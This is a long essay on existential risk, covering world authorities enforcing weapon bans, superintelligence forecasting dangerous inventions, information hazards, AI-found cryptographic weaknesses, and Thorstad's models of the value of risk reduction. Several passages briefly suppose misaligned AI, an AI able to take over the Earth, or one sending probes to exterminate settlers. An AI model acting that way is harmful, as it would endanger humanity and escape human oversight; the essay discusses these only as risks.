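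In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says that removing the risk of value lock-in altogether would be even better than locking in open-minded values (quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). But he also recognises that people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in, which he calls the lock-in paradox. A permanent vulnerability would make the paradox harder to avoid, since at least one prohibition could never safely lapse. Hanson objects that any central power strong enough to limit competition could itself end up imposing permanent values, a danger he thinks MacAskill overlooks in his own proposals.

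A narrow ban may also grow into controls on travel, research and speech. To enforce it, an authority might have to stop people from leaving for uninhabited star systems, where they could build the weapon out of its reach. It might have to restrict AI research if more capable systems could defeat its guards. Finnveden and his co-authors consider it unlikely, but possible, that the guards would remain loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments, in which case the authority might try to stop people from spreading them. MacAskill similarly warns that minimal moral norms could lead inexorably to a fuller lock-in.

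Time limits could slow this growth. The core ban would continue unless people deliberately ended it, but every additional restriction would expire after, say, 20 years unless people outside the authority renewed it. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep humanity's options open. But an expiry date is useful only if someone can make the authority obey it, and an authority strong enough to disarm great powers might ignore it. The founders could try to design the AI guards to obey the time limits, but people's freedom would then depend on the same unproven methods as their safety.

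An authority that enforced only a weapons ban would let peaceful competition continue. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that competition can push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, as happened with the rise of agriculture. He thinks a world government, strong cooperation between states, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent this in principle. Under such a narrow authority, though, competition over many centuries might favour the groups that gained most from weakening the ban, and they would have a growing say in any vote on its future.

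How well a world authority could be confined to security would depend largely on the weapon it had to control. If it only had to guard enriched uranium, it could leave most of life alone. But if it had to stop people making a weapon from ordinary materials, it would need pervasive surveillance, and so most of the powers of a tyranny, even if its founding rules forbade using them for anything else.

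## Using superintelligence to identify dangerous technologies in advance

If people knew in advance which few inventions could destroy civilisation, they could ban them and would need less surveillance of one another. A superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might identify such inventions before anyone built them. To keep civilisation safe this way, the superintelligence and the people it advised would have to complete four tasks.

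| Task | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| List what can be invented | The list includes every technology that could end civilisation | Someone invents a weapon that nobody had listed |
| Predict effects without a trial | Calculations and safe experiments reveal which inventions are dangerous | Analysts approve a fatal invention, or condemn thousands of harmless ones |
| Keep the finding from becoming a recipe | People learn enough to avoid the danger but not enough to cause it | The warning shows an attacker what to build |
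| Get everyone to refrain | Nobody builds the weapon for as long as no defence exists | One government, company or person goes ahead |

Failure at any one of these four tasks could be enough for disaster. If each task had an independent 90% chance of success for a given technology, all four would succeed only 66% of the time. For the whole process to be 99% reliable, each task would have to be about 99.75% reliable.

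### Mapping the possible inventions

In Bostrom's amended urn, where a ball's texture hints at its colour, the value of foresight depends on how reliable the hints are. Suppose the urn holds 100,000 balls, ten of them black, and a superintelligence recognises 99% of the black balls by touch but mistakes 1% of the others for black. It would wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless inventions and have about a 10% chance of missing at least one black ball.

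Giving up 1% of all inventions to false alarms would be a modest loss, and unlike a surveillance system's false alarms, these wouldn't send anyone to prison. But the loss could be larger because some inventions depend on others. If each flagged invention were a necessary step towards 20 others, people could lose about a fifth of everything they might have invented.

Ćirković proposes a "tech tree" for real technology, with the dangerous branches marked. In many strategy games, this diagram shows which inventions a player needs before others become available. He thinks researchers could draw a real one by building on exploratory engineering, the study of machines that known physics allows but nobody can yet make. Strumia's calculations about triggering vacuum decay are work of this kind. To illustrate a finished map, he describes a database in Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, in which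 a user can pull out any invention and see all the others it requires. Existing methods are much more modest. He discusses one that combines techniques such as expert surveys and patent analysis to rank technologies, which researchers have applied to the aerospace industry. It compares options that engineers have already thought of, so it would not reveal a weapon that nobody had imagined.

Ćirković expects critics to object that the space of possible technologies is too complex to map. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright thought no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. But these examples support the critics at least as much, because Wright understood aeroplanes better than almost anyone and still could not foresee what they would soon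 do.

A superintelligence would presumably forecast better than Wright, but even it could not examine every possibility. There are about 170 million billion ways to combine three techniques from a million known ones. A superintelligence might do better to work backwards from disasters, asking what could release enormous energy, copy itself or infect nearly everyone, and then how somebody might make such a thing. This would greatly narrow the search, but it would miss any disaster that the searcher could not already describe. Before physicists discovered the atomic nucleus, even a very careful list of energy sources would have left out nuclear energy, the most dangerous of them.

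The forecasters would also have to stay ahead of the inventors, who might have equally capable AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some dangers will arrive before people have a superintelligence they can trust to help with them. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) therefore recommends speeding up particular uses of AI, including forecasting new technologies and their strategic effects. Companies will probably develop the most profitable uses quickly anyway, but Forethought thinks a deliberate effort could bring some neglected ones forward by many months or even years. When AI is improving fast, a few months might determine whether people learn about a dangerous weapon before someone builds it.

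### Collingridge's dilemma

Bostrom cites David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) on the difficulty of steering invention. Collingridge's dilemma is that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, manufacturers began using CFCs in refrigerators around 1930, but scientists did not warn that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer until 1974, when industries around the world relied on them.

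A superintelligence could make a technology's effects much easier to predict in advance where they follow from known laws. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which they describe, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one year. But they add that AlphaFold mainly predicts a protein's final shape and does not fully solve the problem of predicting its biological properties. Predicting whether a new microbe could cause a pandemic would require knowing much more than the shapes of its proteins.

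Scientists have sometimes made great progress by reasoning, without new experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Einstein developed general relativity from mathematics and thought experiments as well as from data. Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging example. Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, but nobody knew of an element that could sustain one until after experimenters discovered the fission of uranium in 1938. A superintelligence might have worked out earlier, from the measured masses of nuclei, that splitting uranium would release energy. But a chain reaction also depends on how many neutrons each split releases, which would have been much harder to calculate.

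Nielsen points out that science relies on many facts that someone has to observe, sometimes over a long period. He expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks, partly because robots could collect data much faster than people, but he also expects new ones to appear. High-energy physics is likely to remain slow, since reasoning cannot substitute for experiments in a giant collider.

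Sometimes the experiment that would show whether a technology is dangerous is itself too dangerous to run. Researchers can't safely release a pathogen to find out whether it would cause a pandemic, so they rely on safer substitutes, such as tests on cells or animals. A superintelligence could design better substitutes, but even these can produce dangerous surprises. Nielsen mentions researchers who accidentally made mousepox more lethal, which led to fears that somebody could make smallpox more lethal in the same way.

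Effects that depend on human reactions are also difficult to predict, because a forecaster would have to predict how billions of people would respond, including how they would respond to the forecast. If those people had AI advisers as capable as the forecaster, predicting their decisions might take as much thought as making them. Bostrom imagines a "runaway mob" that grows as it kills everyone who refuses to join. Whether such a mob could spread might depend on an invention that seems unrelated to violence, such as a new way of paying people anonymously. Ćirković acknowledges that the greatest threats might work through society's reactions, for instance if advances in neurotechnology distorted public debate far more than fake videos do.

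Superintelligence would also help people replace an established technology. It could invent a substitute and plan the changeover, making the changeover much cheaper. But companies that profited from the old technology would still resist, and the people in charge would still need time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations. He believed that the American government would have taken a very different and much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

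No amount of intelligence would make a late response to an easy method of mass destruction adequate. Unlike a harmful refrigerant, which people can replace, a recipe for such a weapon cannot be withdrawn once it has spread. The danger therefore has to be identified before the discovery becomes public.

### Warnings that contain recipes

If a superintelligence worked out in detail how a few people could destroy civilisation, it would have invented the weapon. Its finding would be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk in this way. Nielsen describes a similar problem for people arguing that superintelligence is dangerous, because the most direct way to convince sceptics is to describe a concrete route to catastrophe, which most people are wisely reluctant to do.

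When Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939, they explained, according to Nielsen, which materials could undergo fission, how this could lead to an explosion, and what American institutions should do about it. The warning helped persuade the government that the danger was real. After further prompting from Britain, the government responded by trying to build the bomb as quickly as possible. A government that learned of a new weapon from a superintelligence might do the same, especially if it feared that its rivals had received the same advice.

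Past attempts at secrecy are not encouraging. Szilard persuaded some physicists to stop publishing on fission, but others objected because they wanted credit for their work or considered openness sacred. Scientists' debate over whether to withhold certain avian flu results drew more attention to them than ordinary publication would have. American law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret, whoever discovers it, until the government releases it. Yet in the late 1970s the magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Bostrom, who gives these examples, calls scientists' efforts to censor themselves "fairly half-hearted and ineffectual". He also points out that successful suppression might leave no trace in the public record, so the known cases may make secrecy look harder than it is.

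A superintelligence could make secrecy easier because fewer people would need to know why a line of research was dangerous. It could announce the danger without explaining it, and people might believe it if its earlier forecasts had been reliable. Forethought suggests that trusted AI forecasters could help rival parties agree on what to expect. But even an unexplained ban would show where the danger lay, so a government that wanted to hide one dangerous project among a hundred would have to ban the 99 harmless ones too.

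The public would also be unable to tell a real danger from a pretext. Howard Morland, who wrote the *Progressive* article, argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off-limits helped the nuclear establishment keep making weapons unchallenged. A government that acted on secret warnings from an AI would be even harder to hold to account.

Even perfect secrecy does not prevent other people from making the same discovery. Suppose 20 research groups each have an independent 1% chance per year of finding a dangerous method. The chance that none of them has found it is about 13% after ten years and about 0.2% after 30. Advanced AI would probably make rediscovery more likely, since anyone with a similar system could ask it similar questions. To keep the method secret, developers would have to prevent every sufficiently capable system from working it out for anyone who might misuse it.

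### Finding weaknesses in cryptography

A recent case shows that AI can give early warning of dangers, but also that separate developers may make similar discoveries independently. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed two days earlier that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. The agency said there was no immediate threat and that it did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

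The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the American government and are withholding their methods. They can also recommend a replacement, because the United States already has newer standards that use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. In Britain, according to Martin, the newer kind of encryption already protects about 70% of internet traffic. Cryptographers designed it in case quantum computers broke the older methods, but it also helps against this danger, which they had not predicted.

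However, if Anthropic and OpenAI made such discoveries at about the same time, others probably can too, although the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. They point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing down legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy gives defenders time to replace the old algorithms but does not make those algorithms safe.

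The companies publish some of these findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried much less risk. The attack on HAWK, which was designed to withstand quantum computers, shows that a replacement scheme can have its own weaknesses.

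These discoveries are impressive but do not test whether AI can foresee unknown technologies. The algorithms already existed, and cryptographers knew exactly what it would mean to break one. The results are also easier to check than a forecast that a new weapon would destroy civilisation, since nobody can confirm such a forecast by using the weapon. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, anyone can verify a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and checking whether it recovers the secret keys. Subtler results, such as the one on AES, are harder to check. Even when a computer has verified a proof, an expert often has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

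Success in forecasting contests would be weak evidence for a similar reason. The organisers typically write questions that will have clear answers within months and score the probabilities that people or AI systems gave. A system could excel at this without being able to think of new inventions, because the organisers must already have thought of any invention they ask about. Forecasters also can't build up a record of predicting the end of civilisation. Anyone relying on a forecaster's general record would have to assume that skill at ordinary questions carries over to unprecedented ones.

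A more informative test would be to train an AI system only on texts written before 1933 and see whether it could foresee nuclear weapons. Success would show that such foresight is sometimes possible. But the testers would know which of the system's many warnings to take seriously, an advantage nobody would have with a new danger.

### Banning a few technologies or giving up invention

If a superintelligence identified a dangerous technology, people could ban that technology and continue developing the rest. The alternative, general relinquishment, would stop all technological development and so cause the "permanent stagnation" that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. It could also harm people alive today, who would continue to die of ageing and to suffer in ways that better technology could prevent.

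Selective bans can mean giving up very little by comparison. Bostrom discourages work on enriching uranium with lasers because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly compensate for making bombs easier to build. He also advises against developing ways for one person to alter the Earth's climate drastically. In these cases the danger is fairly clear and the benefit is small. A ban would be much harder to justify for an invention that could cure most diseases but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending civilisation.

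Uncertainty about whether a technology is dangerous also makes it harder to get everyone to refrain from using it. Bostrom considers a variation on the first atomic test, in which careful calculations give a 1% chance that the bomb will ignite the atmosphere, and another ten years of study would settle the question. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 23 million expected deaths. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. A superintelligence could resolve this dilemma if the study required only calculation, because it might finish in days. If the answer depended on a slow experiment, the rivals would still have reason to race.

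Researchers often defend dangerous work by saying that if they don't do it, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that if a scientist's work didn't affect when a discovery happened, it would be a waste of time and money. If the work does bring the discovery forward, stopping would delay the danger.

Forethought notes that a single company or research group can usually speed up a useful application of AI by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require widespread agreement. Where a defence is possible, it therefore makes sense to put much of the effort into developing it first. If no defence will ever be possible, safety would depend on banning the technology and on whatever enforcement the ban needed.

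Such a ban would tend to become harder to maintain as the surrounding sciences advanced. In Bostrom's story of easy nukes, it takes a genius to discover the bomb at first, but eventually any inventive science student could do it. A government could ban the neighbouring fields too, but progress elsewhere might then bring people close to those fields, and the government would have to extend the ban again.

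How far the ban had to grow would depend on how many routes to the weapon the superintelligence had found. If many of them started from ordinary chemistry or computing, the ban might eventually cover so much that it amounted to the general relinquishment Bostrom rejects.

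## What lasting danger does to the case for focusing on the AI transition

Many people who work on existential risk believe that reducing it matters far more than almost anything else, because a catastrophe would also destroy the millions of years that might have followed. They often also believe that the risk is exceptionally high now, mainly because of AI. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that these beliefs are in tension. If risk is high and stays high, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this century, so surviving the century adds less future than people suppose.

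### What a safer century is worth

Thorstad's simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every completed century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of completing i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 at a risk of 0.1%. These values are one century less than the expected lifetime of 1/r centuries, where r is the risk per century, because the century of the catastrophe is given no value.

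Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks as they were. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v,

whatever r is. Take a cut of one tenth. If r is 20%, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. If r is 1%, the chance rises only from 99% to 99.1%, but survival is worth 100 centuries, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth no more than v.

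Reducing this century's risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the lasting risk is higher. A one-point reduction gains 0.05v if the lasting risk is 20%, and v if it is 1%.

Work on the AI transition can still be important even if the danger lasts. With 8.3 billion people alive, cutting a 20% risk of extinction to 18% would save 166 million of them in expectation, not counting anyone born later. *High risk, low reward* accepts that some efforts may be worth their cost for people alive today, but disputes the claim that their value is astronomical.

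Future centuries may be worth more than this one, which would make reducing risk more valuable, but the gain is much smaller when lasting risk is high because few civilisations survive to benefit. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting a 20% risk by one tenth under several kinds of growth. The cut is worth 0.5v if the value of a century rises in proportion to the time elapsed, 4.5v if it rises with the square of the time, and 60.5v if it rises with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction. With cubic growth and a risk of 0.2%, the same cut is worth about 75 million v.

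In all these models, value grows slowly at first, but transformative AI might make it jump. If every century after the transition were worth a million times as much as this one, because far more people lived far better lives, the cut would be worth about 80,000v even at a lasting risk of 20%. The conclusion that survival adds little value therefore assumes no such jump.

### If the danger ends

The time of perils hypothesis changes the result much more. Let the risk be r for N centuries, counting this one, and then fall to a lower level, q, for good. Cutting this century's risk by f is now worth

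fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q.

The part before the plus sign is what people gain during the dangerous period, and it cannot exceed fv. The rest of the gain comes from a better chance of reaching safety. The table applies the formula to cutting a 20% risk by one tenth. Thorstad gives the figures for two or more dangerous centuries and a later risk of 1% or less, and the other figures follow from the same model.

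| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (it never falls) | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(One sentence in the paper pairs 160v with a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table give that figure for 0.01%.)

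People who focus on the AI transition usually assume something like the bottom left corner, with one dangerous century and then near-perfect safety. In that case, the cut is worth 2,000 times as much as it would be if the risk never fell. Thorstad concludes that an astronomical value becomes very hard to defend if the dangerous period approaches 50 centuries or the later risk is as high as 1%.

He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and can then expect a long life, so it makes sense to spend heavily on improving the odds. The second will almost certainly die within the year and would do better to enjoy the time left.

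A higher present risk strengthens the case for reducing it only up to r = 1/N, where the factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) in the formula is largest. If the danger lasts two centuries, cutting the present risk by a tenth becomes more valuable as that risk rises, up to 50%. If the danger lasts ten centuries, this holds only up to about 10%.

### Why Thorstad doubts that risk will fall

Thorstad examines three mechanisms that might bring risk down without AI.

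The risk might fall if humanity grows wiser. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad finds this short on detail and tries to estimate how much unity could achieve. A united humanity would protect at most 20 times as many people as a country with 5% or more of the world's population, and China and India each have over 15%. By his reckoning, it would therefore have at most 20 times as much reason as such a country to reduce the risk, but getting from 20% to 0.01% takes a 2,000-fold reduction. This estimate leaves out the main benefit of unity, which could end arms races and let governments enforce bans everywhere. The difficulties with a world authority are a better reason to doubt that unity would be enough.

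Another possible mechanism is wealth. In a model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020, people who grow richer gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. Risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the worst risks come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also be used to push one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the expense to others. Offence-dominant weapons make the problem worse, because extra spending helps only if an effective defence exists.

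Space settlement is the third. Ord estimates the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six and the risk from natural disasters at only one in 10,000, so escaping asteroids would hardly change the total. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop an AI system able to take over the Earth, or a group able to infect everyone on it. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they would take many millennia, and at a risk of 20% per century humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving the next 2,000 years.

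### How much a small chance of safety is worth

Shulman thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a state of lasting safety, but the reply to Thorstad would hold even if the chance were much smaller. Suppose there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 10% per century after the transition, and a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million per century. Surviving the transition is worth 10v in the dangerous case and a million v in the safe one. The expected value is about 10,000v, nearly all of it from the safe case.

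Averaging the risks first would understate the value of survival. The average risk is 9.9% per century, which would make survival worth only about 10v, but the dangerous civilisations soon die out. In this example, safe civilisations are only 1% of the total at the start but about two-thirds of those that last 50 centuries. The economist Martin Weitzman similarly argued that the lowest plausible discount rate is the one that counts over long enough periods.

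Thorstad accepts that, on many assumptions, reducing risk would have astronomical value if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that risk will fall almost to zero and stay there for ever. But he thinks even that small a chance needs an argument. Few quantities rise sharply, drop almost to zero and then stay there, so without an argument he thinks the hypothesis might deserve a probability below one in a million, or even one in a billion. This seems too sceptical. Anyone who thinks risk is high now already accepts that it rose sharply from a level low enough for humanity to last 2,000 centuries. It could now stay high or come down again, and neither is strange enough to deserve a probability of only one in a million.

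He has a better point about what kind of safety people can expect. Suppose risk is 0.01% in most centuries but returns to 20% once every 50 centuries, when somebody invents a new weapon. Civilisation would then last about 240 centuries on average, instead of the 10,000 it would last if risk stayed at 0.01%. Someone who is fairly confident of long periods of low risk may have much less reason to be confident that risk will stay low permanently.

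Thorstad also treats doubt about lasting safety as one discount among several. Someone who at first thinks work for the distant future is 10^15 times better than the alternatives might divide that estimate by 10^5 because of this doubt, and reduce it further because of doubts about moral theory and about whether the future will be good.

The reply can also exaggerate the value of survival by combining the present risk of one possible world with the long future of another. Suppose the world is equally likely to be treacherous or forgiving. In the treacherous world, the risk is 40% during the transition and 10% per century afterwards. In the forgiving world, it is 0.4% during the transition and one in a million per century afterwards. Cutting the transition risk by a tenth is worth 0.4v in the treacherous world and 400v in the forgiving one, or about 200v on average. Multiplying the average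 transition risk by the average value of survival instead gives about 10,000v, which is 50 times too high. If offence dominance makes both the transition and its aftermath dangerous, the true value is nearer the lower figure.

### AI and space settlement as ways to safety

Thorstad sets aside AI, the mechanism his arguments leave most open. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, breaks the AI version of the time of perils into 18 premises. He thinks it reasonable to give all 18 together a low probability, perhaps below 1%. In a footnote, he calculates that if the premises were independent and all necessary, the AI version would be about 0.0004% likely if each premise had a 50% chance of being true, and 0.56% likely if each had a 75% chance.

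These figures are too pessimistic as estimates of whether risk will fall. Bernard warns that such multiplication can mislead and that many of the premises are probably correlated. Most of the 18 premises also concern other matters, such as how dangerous AI is now or whether future lives will be good. Five bear on whether risk falls and stays low: aligned AI can deal with the other existential risks, it can stop misaligned AI, it stays aligned indefinitely, no malicious person ever controls it, and no unknown danger remains. If these five are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 3%. At 75% each, it is 24%. If success means a risk of one in a million, even a 3% chance makes survival worth tens of thousands of centuries, by the arithmetic above.

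Offence dominance matters most for the premise that AI can deal with the other risks. Bernard gives two ways this premise might hold for biological weapons. Technology might not favour attackers, or it might favour them while AI prevents anyone from using the weapons. He doubts that existing evidence can settle whether technology will favour attackers, and he warns that the monitoring needed to prevent use might be politically unacceptable. If defence never catches up, the AI version of the time of perils hypothesis depends on something like the guard whose dangers Bostrom and Caplan describe.

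Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, argues that Thorstad asks too much of space settlement, because not every settlement has to survive. Some groups would leave to get away from everyone else, and might cut off communication for fear of hostile AI or dangerous ideas. Distance would make war between planets difficult and mostly pointless, much as Bolivia and Bhutan have nothing to fight about. If 100 isolated settlements each had an independent 5% chance of lasting, there would be a 99% chance that at least one did.

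A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* objects that an AI bent on extinction could send automated probes, which don't depend on settlers answering a message, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall replies that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlers, and that defenders who could see a probe coming would probably have the advantage. This is plausible for the dangers he discusses. But the 99% figure assumes that the risks to different settlements are independent, and vacuum decay, as he concedes, might reach all of them. Thorstad's point about timing also largely stands, unless AI makes settlement much faster.

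### One more dangerous period, or danger without end

Safety after the AI transition might also be real but temporary. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the simple model to 20 combinations of risk and growth, using years instead of centuries. The table shows the value of reducing extinction risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years, measured in years of the world as it was in 2023.

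| Pattern of risk | Every year equally valuable | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
| One dangerous period, then low risk | 0.0089 | 54,600 |
| Two dangerous periods, with low risk after each | 0.0073 | 44,100 |

By these figures, a second dangerous period lowers the value by just under a fifth (about 25% in the accompanying text). Danger that never ends lowers it by a factor of about 18 without growth and about 160,000 with cubic growth. The exact numbers depend on the model's default settings, but a single later crisis, such as the invention of one weapon that people eventually learn to stop, would only slightly weaken the case for surviving the present one, whereas a permanent vulnerability could weaken it greatly.

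The comparison reverses for measures that last. A measure that reduces risk for 2,000 years is worth about 22% more with two dangerous periods than with one, because it also helps in the second. Muñoz Morán suspects that few measures reduce risk for more than 50 years. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, which summarises the work, concludes that risk reduction has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which relies on many assumptions.

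### Two ways the transition could be decisive

Lasting danger weakens one argument for calling the AI transition decisive, which is that most of the risk falls within it. If the transition carries a 20% risk and every later century carries 10%, about two later centuries are as dangerous as the whole transition. If later centuries carry 0.1%, it takes more than 220 of them. In the 10% case, survivors can expect only about ten centuries, counting the one they are in, and people who want to help the distant future have no special reason to concentrate on AI.

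That conclusion assumes that how the transition goes won't affect later risk, and that nothing else will reduce that risk. It also assumes that the years soon after the transition won't be enormously valuable in themselves.

The transition could instead be decisive because it might produce lasting protection against later risks. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a follow-up to the essay on space, Rendall suggests that a benign superintelligent singleton might neutralise the other existential risks for good. He thinks this is not wildly unlikely, even if the odds are against it. If there is no defence against the later dangers, such a singleton may be the only route to a long future, and whoever emerges from the transition with the most power may decide whether anyone builds it.

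Permanent protection would have to remove nearly all of the risk to produce very large gains. In Thorstad's simple model, where v is the value of one century, removing all risk for N centuries and then letting it return gains exactly Nv. Permanently cutting a 20% risk per century by 90% would gain 45v, while cutting it to 0.01% would gain almost 10,000v.

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the transition and, if it survives, a 20% chance of building a guard that holds later risk at 0.01% per century. Without the guard, later risk is 10% per century. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth about 20v, while raising the chance of the guard by one point is worth about 80v. If the guard were already 90% likely, raising the chance of survival would be worth more. If there were no chance of a guard, the extra point of survival would be worth only 0.1v. Lasting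 danger therefore makes survival alone less valuable and makes it more important what kind of world survives.

This argument also rests on demanding assumptions. The guard must be able to stop the danger, which it could not do if nobody recognised the fatal invention. It must also not become a tyranny. If a permanent tyranny had no value, a guard with an even chance of becoming one would still be worth 5,000v, compared with 10v for no guard. But if a tyranny were as bad as a free future would be good, the same chance would reduce the guard's expected value to zero.

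Finally, a missed opportunity has to be hard to recover. Suppose people fail to build the guard during the transition and then face a 10% risk of catastrophe every century. If each century they survive brings another 20% chance of building it, they have a 64% chance of succeeding before a catastrophe. If each brings only a 1% chance, they have an 8% chance of succeeding. Later chances might be rare if rival powers each had advanced AI or if settlers had already moved beyond anyone's reach, but common if an early disaster persuaded governments to cooperate.

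The two arguments support different choices. Someone who thinks the risk is concentrated in the transition can count any outcome without a catastrophe as a success, but someone who thinks safety depends on a guard would see a peaceful transition that left power divided among mistrustful states as a serious setback. They might be tempted to accept a greater danger of war or tyranny now to avoid it. How much danger it makes sense to accept depends on how likely there is to be another chance to establish a guard later.
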